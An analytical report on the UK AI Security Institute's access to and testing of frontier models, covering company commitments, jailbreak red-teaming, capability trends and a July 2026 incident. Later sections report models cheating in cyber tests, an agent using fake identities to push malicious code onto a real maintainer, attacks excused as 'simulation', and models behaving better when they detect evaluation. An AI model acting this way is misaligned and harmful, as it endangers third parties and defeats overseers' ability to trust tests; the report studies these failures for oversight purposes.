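AISI has published a list of what it needs for a good evaluation. It wants the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. It wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model through an interface. It also asks for regular discussions with the company's own testers, including about their results, so that it can check its findings against theirs.

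The list shows that "access through an interface" can cover many kinds of access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* described the usual arrangement as much more limited, with testers sending prompts through an interface and unable to examine the training data. Access seems to have improved after that. CyberScoop reported that by September 2025 the American and British institutes had between them received models, classifiers (the filters that screen questions and answers) and training data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the work began with consultations and expanded to include access to the company's systems at various stages of development.

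AISI asks for enough time to test, check the results and report back before release. It refers to its tiers but does not give a minimum number of days. Final versions tend to arrive late, so it has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier model that is similar enough to the release version. This would give the testers more time, but nobody has a good definition of "similar enough". The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and that an institute could test one version while the public uses another. Repeating a sample of the tests on the final version would catch some of these differences.

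### Was an interface enough?

The officials who dropped the request for weights had a reasonable case. All four techniques that AISI listed in February 2024, from automated questions to trials with people, work through an interface. So do the helpful-only version and fine-tuning, if the company agrees to provide them. Testers don't need the weights to find out that a model gives a novice expert help in growing a virus.

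Showing that a danger is absent is much harder. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks and that, with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence could "only be conducted at the labs". A model that does badly on the virology questions may have detected the test and underperformed. To rule that out, testers would want to look for signs of concealment inside the model, which they cannot do through an ordinary interface. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue more generally that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

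Models' awareness of being tested was mostly a theoretical problem in 2023, but it has become a practical one. The Cognitive Revolution called it "an open and growing problem" in the introduction to its March 2026 interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

Even with the weights, AISI could have done little at the start of 2025, when, according to TIME, it had neither the specialists nor the equipment to study the inside of a frontier model. Irving said that if the institute built a team for such work and needed the weights, "we will ask again, more intensely". AISI has since moved towards such work. In July 2025 it explained why it was working on white-box methods for controlling AI systems, and that December it published a comparison of ten ways to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Researchers can develop such methods on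 open models, but they would have to apply them to a closed model to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming. The model could stay on the company's machines during the test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends common security controls for outside access, so that worries about theft do not block important tests.

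When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take" and said that outsiders could do far more than he had assumed. He still thought that some work went most smoothly inside the companies, including research that needs full white-box access to the most capable models.

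## How far access lagged the promise

All of these tests depend on AISI getting the model in time, which happened less often than the announcements implied. TIME reported that by January 2025, nineteen months after Sunak's speech, the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch, and named Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Gemini Ultra, released in February 2024, seems to have been the only one in the eight months after the pledge.

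### The first tests and the companies' complaints

On 5 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the institute's chair wrote in *Third progress report* that the institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies" (Hogarth, 2024). He did not name the companies or the models, or say how many there were. Google released Gemini Ultra to paying customers three days later, so that model was probably among those tested.

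In the same week the Financial Times reported that the companies were getting impatient. People close to them said the companies wanted AISI to work faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). A government spokesperson replied that AISI would share findings "as appropriate" and that, where it found risks, it would expect developers to take "any relevant action ahead of launching". The reply only partly answered the question about faults and did not address how long the tests would take.

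Both questions matter to a company with a launch date. If nobody has fixed the length of a test, the company must either leave an open-ended gap in its schedule or launch before the results arrive. If the testers report a problem two days before launch, somebody has to decide whether it is serious. The company could legally ignore the warning, but selling a model after a government had called it dangerous would look terrible if anything went wrong. Giving early access was therefore risky for the companies, even though AISI had no power over them.

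The complaints are also decent evidence that some testing was happening, since companies have little reason to complain about the pace of tests that haven't started. The complaints don't show how many companies were involved.

Official accounts differ on how much AISI had done. In March, the government's press release *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* credited the institute with the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models", in the plural. In May, UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* said the same Budget announcement referred to a test of "a frontier model before it was deployed". The institute also said it had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies and would share more in due course. Perhaps it had finished one pre-release test by the time of the Budget and had begun others, which would make Hogarth's plural accurate.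 Hogarth may instead have been describing a plan as existing practice.

### The reports of April 2024

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether developers had given AISI access to the new models they were about to release, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records her reply that the institute was the first in the world to test both before and after deployment. She would not say which models it was testing, calling that "highly commercially sensitive information".

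Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed the institute to test a model before release. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's later summary of the story, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give the institute access to an unreleased model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, drawing on the same article, said that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

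The companies gave several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Others at the companies worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow down releases. The Center for AI Safety concluded that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests.

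Some of the newsletter's readers doubted that the companies had ever made a commitment. Another reader pointed out that the companies had not denied the agreement when journalists asked about it, which would be strange if they had never made one. This argument is not very strong, because a press officer might well prefer talking about practical difficulties to contradicting the prime minister in public.

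In May the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide "the requested pre-release access" for their latest models, which suggests that AISI had asked for it. But the Ada Lovelace Institute was citing recent press reports, and the newsletter and the parliamentary committee relied on Politico too, so all these accounts may come from a single article. The best independent check is TIME's later reporting, which fits Politico's account because only one of the three models TIME named, Gemini Ultra, had come out by April 2024.

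### The committee asks for names

The Commons committee published its report on 28 May, five weeks before a general election, and addressed its recommendations to the next government. By then AISI had published results for five models, all of which were already public. The committee could not establish whether Politico was right, but wrote that the suggestions of missing access, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust.

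The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to disclose which models the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had tested before release, how it had tested them and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made changes as a result, whether any had declined to make changes, and which models AISI had been unable to get, and why. The committee said the government should name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification.

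The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in its report that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. In its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, it omitted the word "reported". The omission matters because a minister who named a company would be accusing it of breaking a promise whose terms nobody had published. A Computer Weekly reporter preparing *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* asked DSIT whether the department had tested all the promised models before release, and got no response.

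The new Labour government's reply appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the government said AISI was working with multiple developers but could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. A summary by another law firm, Wiggin, also titled *Governance of AI*, adds that work was continuing on securing agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after release. Some agreements were therefore still unfinished a year and a half after the pledge, though these may have been with companies that had made no pledge.

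Commercial sensitivity is a poor reason for withholding the whole list. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced in their launch documents that AISI had tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the government would have revealed nothing by repeating it. The government had a better reason not to name companies that had refused, because a company shamed in public might withhold its next model. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

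### Two claims that outsiders could not check

A company has good reason to keep an unreleased model secret. Competitors would like to know when it is coming, and customers might put off buying the current one. But because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are testing a model or have been refused access to it.

Donelan's reply was compatible with full cooperation from every company or from only one. If AISI was testing a model in April 2024 that was due for release in June, she could not have named it in the Commons, and the developer would not have mentioned it to Politico. She could have given the same answer even if that developer had refused access, because AISI was by then testing at least some models.

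Hogarth's statement and Politico's report could both be true. Hogarth wrote of "leading AI companies" without saying that they included OpenAI or Anthropic. Politico described the situation in mid-April, and a company could have handed over a model the following week. Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, so if AISI tested it before release, AISI must have received it within about two months of Politico's article.

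But this justification for secrecy no longer applies once the model is on sale. When Donelan answered Greg Clark, Gemini Ultra had been available for two months and Claude 3 for six weeks. She could have said whether AISI had tested either of them in advance without revealing any company's plans. Test results can contain dangerous information, and *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, gave this as the reason the institute could not publish all of its findings. That reason does not justify withholding the name of a released model or the date on which testers received it.

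Ilott and Leung also wrote that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced ones. They did not say how many of the 16 it had tested before release. The later total of more than 30, which a minister repeated to Parliament in October 2025 according to Hansard, does not separate out pre-release tests either. These totals show that AISI was busy but are little evidence of whether it got models early, because it can test a public model without any special access.

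### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind looked like the most cooperative company in the spring of 2024. A year later it was the one in trouble. It had given earlier generations of Gemini to AISI, as Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted, but it would not say whether it had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main events, mostly from the campaign group PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, were these:

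- On 25 March 2025 Google released the model free of charge as an "experimental" version, with no published information about safety tests.
- On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release. The statement did not address Fortune's questions about the British and American institutes.
- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a safety report because the release was experimental.
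- On 16 April Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests. The card did not mention outside testers.
- On 28 April Google updated the card to say that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them.
- On 29 August PauseAI published a letter of complaint from 60 British parliamentarians.

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after the model's release on 25 March. Yet its spokesperson, replying to the letter, told Fortune that its models underwent safety checks by AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Most readers would take that to mean AISI had tested the model before its release. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

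This is the clearest case of late access to a major model, because Google confirmed it. Whether Google broke its word is harder to say, since neither the June 2023 pledge nor the Seoul commitments required access before release. Even PauseAI accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment. It used the word "explicitly" only for Google's failure to say whether governments had taken part in the testing, information Google supplied in August, five months after the release. On the firmer reading of the Bletchley agreement, Google would have broken its promise unless some other government had tested the model before release, and Google did not tell TIME that one had.

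Google's best defence, that an experimental release is not a full launch, is weak. The company said it used such releases to get feedback from a limited rollout and would publish a model card when the model went into production. If AISI received the model after 25 March but before the final version came out, Google could call that pre-deployment testing. That would be reasonable for a trial with a thousand selected users, but within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME, and anyone who wanted help with a cyber-attack could use it.

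The parliamentarians therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of the government agencies and outside groups that had tested each release, with the exact dates of testing. The dates would let an outsider work out how long AISI had the model before launch, which neither AISI's totals nor Google's statement shows.

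PauseAI's British director told TIME that other companies had apparently broken their commitments too, and that the group had picked Google because it was nearby. By September 2025 the companies' positions had more or less reversed since spring 2024. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) contrasted civil society's worries about how Google DeepMind releases models with OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to build "cosier relationships with testing bodies".

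### The record by release

For the models of 2023 and early 2024, the table relies mostly on Politico's general statement that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models. Entries marked "apparently not" are inferred from that statement. Those marked "not checked" are open questions rather than refusals.

| Model and company | Public release | Did AISI or its predecessor have it first? | Basis |
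|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | Apparently not | Politico, April 2024 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Apparently not; Meta had made no promise yet | Politico, April 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | Apparently not | Politico, April 2024 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind) | February 2024 | Yes | Three unnamed people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | Reportedly not | Center for AI Safety, citing Politico |
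| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | Apparently not | Politico, April 2024 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Not checked | OpenAI's launch documents may say |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024, upgraded in October | Yes, though TIME does not specify the version | Anthropic's launch documents, according to TIME |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Preview in September 2024, full version in December | Yes, though TIME does not specify the version | OpenAI's launch documents, according to TIME |
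| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 (Anthropic) | February and May 2025 | Not checked | Anthropic's launch documents may say |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | No, only after release | Google's statement to TIME |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Not checked | Meta's launch documents may say |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Not checked | OpenAI's launch documents may say |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Not checked | Google's launch documents may say |

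### Why access came late

Much of the early delay was probably the government's own doing. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher. The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. If OpenAI had handed over an unreleased model on the day of Sunak's speech, the government would have had hardly anyone able to test it properly. The shortage of staff explains the delay well for the models of 2023, but less well for Claude 3, which came out in March 2024, after AISI had started testing before release. Even then, the institute may have been able to run only one test at a time. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that it "now" had the people and tools to run several testing exercises at once, which suggests that earlier it had not.

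The promises' vague wording made delay easy to excuse, but it can't be the main cause of the delay. Even close observers disagreed about who had promised what. The parliamentary committee wrote of nine developers and an agreement at Bletchley, while the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic and a commitment made before the summit. Yet by the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to give AISI models before release. Nobody had rewritten the promises by then, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024 gave Britain no new claim to the two companies' models.

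Some companies may have preferred to deal only with their own government. Meta's spokesperson came close to saying so, and Google DeepMind, the first to cooperate, has its headquarters in London. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* says the two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, so a company could hope to satisfy both with one round of tests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and AISI later tested models jointly with it. The explanation fits Meta best. It fits Anthropic less well if the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that AISI tested was the June version, because Anthropic would have dealt with the British two months before it signed with the Americans.

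Short release schedules probably explain more of the later cases. AISI's quickest tests took a few days and its fuller ones weeks, while the companies were racing each other to release models. Jack Clark's remark about difficulty, the complaints in the Financial Times and the fear of slower launches all support this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example. By March 2025 AISI had the staff to test it, had worked with Google before and was in the same city. Google has not explained why AISI got the model late, but when it opened the model to free users it wrote that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

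## What the tests told British officials

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year, most of them likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the time. Officials therefore learned how far the technology had advanced even from tests of models already on sale.

AISI published its first results in May 2024 (AISI, 2024). It had tested five public models on hacking puzzles, giving them tools to write and run code. The most capable models solved more than half of the puzzles aimed at high-school students, which is some way short of what a professional attacker can do.

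The earliest pre-release test with a known result was of Google's Gemini Ultra. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that AISI found no significant risks that were not already known. The model might have had no dangerous abilities, or only the same ones as its competitors. AISI could also have missed something, because it was three months old when Google released the model and was still building its tests. Still, the result gave officials no reason to press Google for a delay, which was probably what they most needed to know at the time.

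### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

More is public about two models that AISI tested jointly with its American counterpart. The institutes published their reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, according to AISI's list of posts. They tested the models on biology, cyber-attacks, software engineering and general reasoning, compared the results with those of other models, and tried to get round Claude's safeguards.

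Claude was better than any other model the institutes had tested at software tasks that might help to speed up AI research, TIME reported. It was also far ahead in biological research, according to the summary in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. But testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards, and weak safeguards are more worrying in a model with dangerous capabilities. However, skill in biological research does not necessarily make a model useful to a weapons programme, and the testers had used harmless substitutes for the most sensitive questions.

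The o1 results are harder to interpret. Raconteur reports that o1 posed about the same cyber risk as Claude. In biology it performed about as well as a model that Raconteur calls "GPT-o4", presumably GPT-4o, but it did worse in general reasoning and coding, even though OpenAI had built o1 specifically to reason through difficult problems. A likely explanation is that o1 was unreliable in the tests and had trouble with the tools. A model's score as an agent depends partly on the software that connects it to its tools, and testers who have just received a new model have had little time to adapt that software. With better-fitting tools, o1 might have scored much higher.

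The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the institutes acknowledged their limited time and resources and expected real users to find more ways past the safeguards. The center, an American advocacy group, thought this was a bad sign for other companies, since Anthropic has a reputation for being more careful than most. But Raconteur described Claude's safeguards as less robust than o1's, which gives some reason to doubt that inference. A company's reputation may be a poor guide to how well a particular model is protected.

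### Attacking the safeguards in 2025

AISI continued to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards through 2025. Its specialists posed as attackers, looked for weaknesses and reported them so that the companies could fix them. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked.

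An outsider has to guess from refusals what a filter blocks, while a tester who has seen the design can go straight to its likely weak points. The extra information therefore probably helped AISI find more problems in the same time. It also means the time AISI needs to defeat a safeguard does not directly measure how long a criminal would need.

AISI left it to the companies to describe individual weaknesses and repairs, and gave no total for either. The best evidence of progress comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak for each, meaning a single method that makes a model answer many kinds of harmful request. They concentrated on biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. Jailbreaking the earlier system took an expert ten minutes using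 a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". The arithmetic is right, but AISI compared only two systems, which it did not name, on one subject. Once the expert had found the second attack, it worked about as well as the first. The later safeguards therefore made an attack much harder to find but did not reduce what a successful attacker could get.

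AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Basic, publicly available methods still worked on some recent systems, and most were easier to attack on subjects other than biology. Systems answered a few harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance, capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.097).

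AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. For officials, this may be the most useful finding from the tests. Safeguards don't improve automatically as models get better, so a government can't just wait for stronger ones. It has a reason to ask each company how much work it has put into them, and to ask again about the next model.

AISI's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The stronger systems appeared after companies had added new refusal training and real-time monitoring, and had become faster at finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, ministers credit AISI's findings with helping to strengthen safeguards. That is plausible, but the companies also had their own testers and reasons to make these changes.

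Officials also learned about safeguards without special access. Raconteur cites 1.8 million attempts to make 22 anonymised models break their rules, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. These figures apparently come from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. A competition attracts far more attackers than a government could employ, but it can only cover models that the organisers are allowed to let outsiders test.

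### What two years of tests revealed

A pre-release test measures how well one model does on one set of tasks. By giving successive models the same tasks, AISI could also measure how fast they were improving and see when they overtook human experts. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies until it published that report in December 2025.

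| What AISI measured | Earlier models | Best models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9 per cent solved, late 2023 | 50 per cent |
| Software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more | Under 5 per cent, late 2023 | Over 40 per cent |
| Longest cyber tasks that models could complete half the time | Under ten minutes of expert work, early 2023 | Over an hour |
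| Open-ended biology questions, compared with experts | 40 per cent below, 2022 | 60 per cent above |
| Eleven simplified tasks related to self-replication | Under 5 per cent, early 2023 | Over 60 per cent |

The baseline in the biology row comes from more than 280 difficult questions that AISI wrote and gave to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent. A model 60 per cent above that baseline would score about 61 per cent, so even the best models still got many of the questions wrong. Models first outscored the experts at the beginning of 2024. An official who saw only one test that year might reasonably have attributed a model's slight lead to the choice of questions. The lead then grew for two years, which made it much harder to dismiss.

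AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate the length grows eightfold in two years, so defences that take two years to build should be designed for attackers with much better models than today's. AISI warned against treating the trends as a forecast. In May 2026 it reported that the doubling time in its cyber tests had shrunk to a few months and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend.

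The series also showed where models were still weak. In 2025 they could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but struggled to put the sequences in the right order. On the self-replication tasks they were fairly good at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and much worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. An overall success rate of 60 per cent does not reflect this difference, which matters because a model that can't do the last step cannot replicate.

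AISI also measured how much models help people by asking non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The ratio between the two groups' success rates is smaller than the ratio of their odds. If, for example, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply that about 54 per cent of the group with the model did.

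Models also helped novices with real laboratory work, which is harder than writing a protocol. Participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed, though this may be partly because more determined participants asked more questions.

AISI did not name most of the models in the report, so readers cannot tell which company is falling behind. Many of the graphs show only the best result achieved so far, which can never fall. This is the right way to measure what the most capable attacker could use, but it would not reveal a new model that was worse than the last one.

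### Why a low score proves little

AISI thinks it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. In one experiment, researchers spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model. Its score on a set of practice cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, although the model had not changed. The improved setup needed about 13 per cent as much text processing as an unimproved one to solve a quarter of the tasks.

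AISI's quickest pre-release tests take less than two weeks. If a company hands over a model a few days before launch, the testers will probably miss some of what a patient attacker could get out of it later. In 2026 AISI found that giving agents more computing power also changed their scores, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and only on similar tasks. A model that solves 60 per cent of one set of problems will probably solve about 60 per cent of others drawn from the same set, but officials can't infer from this how it will perform in a real attack.

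Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's tests are "not 'government safety certificates'". If a company passes every test, that shows only that AISI, with the methods and time it had, did not find a problem.

### Cyber-attacks in 2026

The most striking results of 2026 came from tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" over earlier ones in a field that was already moving fast. It solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks, according to the figures repeated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a post on the personal blog AppSec Adventures. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025. Less than two years before the Mythos evaluation, AISI was reporting on puzzles for high-school students.

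AISI also tested the model on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", in which the agent has to break into a practice company network and take it over completely. The attack requires 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Each step depends on the previous ones, so a model cannot do well just by knowing a lot of separate tricks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

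OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had finished it in three of ten, but with so few attempts, chance could easily account for the difference. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence that it was more capable.

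AISI concluded that Mythos might already be able to attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had got into their networks, according to UC Today. AISI could not say the same about well-defended companies, such as banks, because its practice networks have no security staff to stop an attack and no tools to detect one, and real defenders react unpredictably.

The institute also used its tests to compare models from different countries. In July 2026 it and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber skills. Measuring such a gap requires access to the American models as well.

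That month AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning that models sometimes reached an answer by a route the testers had not intended. This made the scores harder to interpret, because a model that succeeds through a shortcut may have shown a different ability from the one being tested. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and warned that the monitor would miss some cases.

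In one case the testers had accidentally made a task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI published the case on 21 July, four days before a more serious incident began.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI compared an established practice network with a new one. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and asked each agent to find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also turned off the companies' filters against cyber misuse.

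On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had created several false identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

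AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour, but 21 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often it would recur. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. It left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not independent.

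AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, although in others it misbehaved even when it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that the need for such an instruction "was not clear in advance", partly because the developers had trained these models to follow written principles. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that a better prompt might have prevented this deception, but thought no prompt could rule out every misunderstanding.

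The more avoidable mistake was leaving the internet open. AISI admitted that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The impossible task that set off the earlier alert should have been a warning, since it also involved a persistent agent, a faulty test and access to outside services. AISI was not the only tester to have such problems. OpenAI (2026) said the same day that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

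AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, helped with the work. AISI resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

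For about two months, then, officials had less information about the most dangerous cyber abilities of new models, though no company was to blame. The pause did not stop all research on the problem. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's previous models. A simulated internet is less realistic than the real one, but testers can use it to look for this behaviour without putting anyone at risk.

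### What Mythos 5 revealed about earlier tests

Before the incident, AISI's tests of how models behave had been more encouraging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, acted as research assistants at an AI company. The tests found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. UK AISI warned at the time that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

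The results do not contradict each other, since the models and situations were different. But they show that officials can infer little about one setting from a good result in another. Anthropic had a similar experience with separate security incidents. It wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of such severe misbehaviour, and has since expanded its own tests to include a hacking task with no permitted solution.

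AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and examined the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

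Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. They reject the argument that a model which thinks everything is simulated has done nothing wrong, and that the test therefore reveals little about its behaviour in the real world. The July incident supports their view, because the model's targets were real people. A company that had dismissed the same behaviour in an earlier simulation would have missed a useful warning.

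Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training, or the newer models could have been better at recognising a test.

### Models that recognise a test

By December 2026 this had become a problem for almost any test of how a model behaves. In a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended. The figure comes from the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the results in more detail. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

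A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour as a result. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is closer to what officials need. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

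A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task where cheating was easy. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and the author calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a model could do well in AISI's tests and behave noticeably worse with customers.

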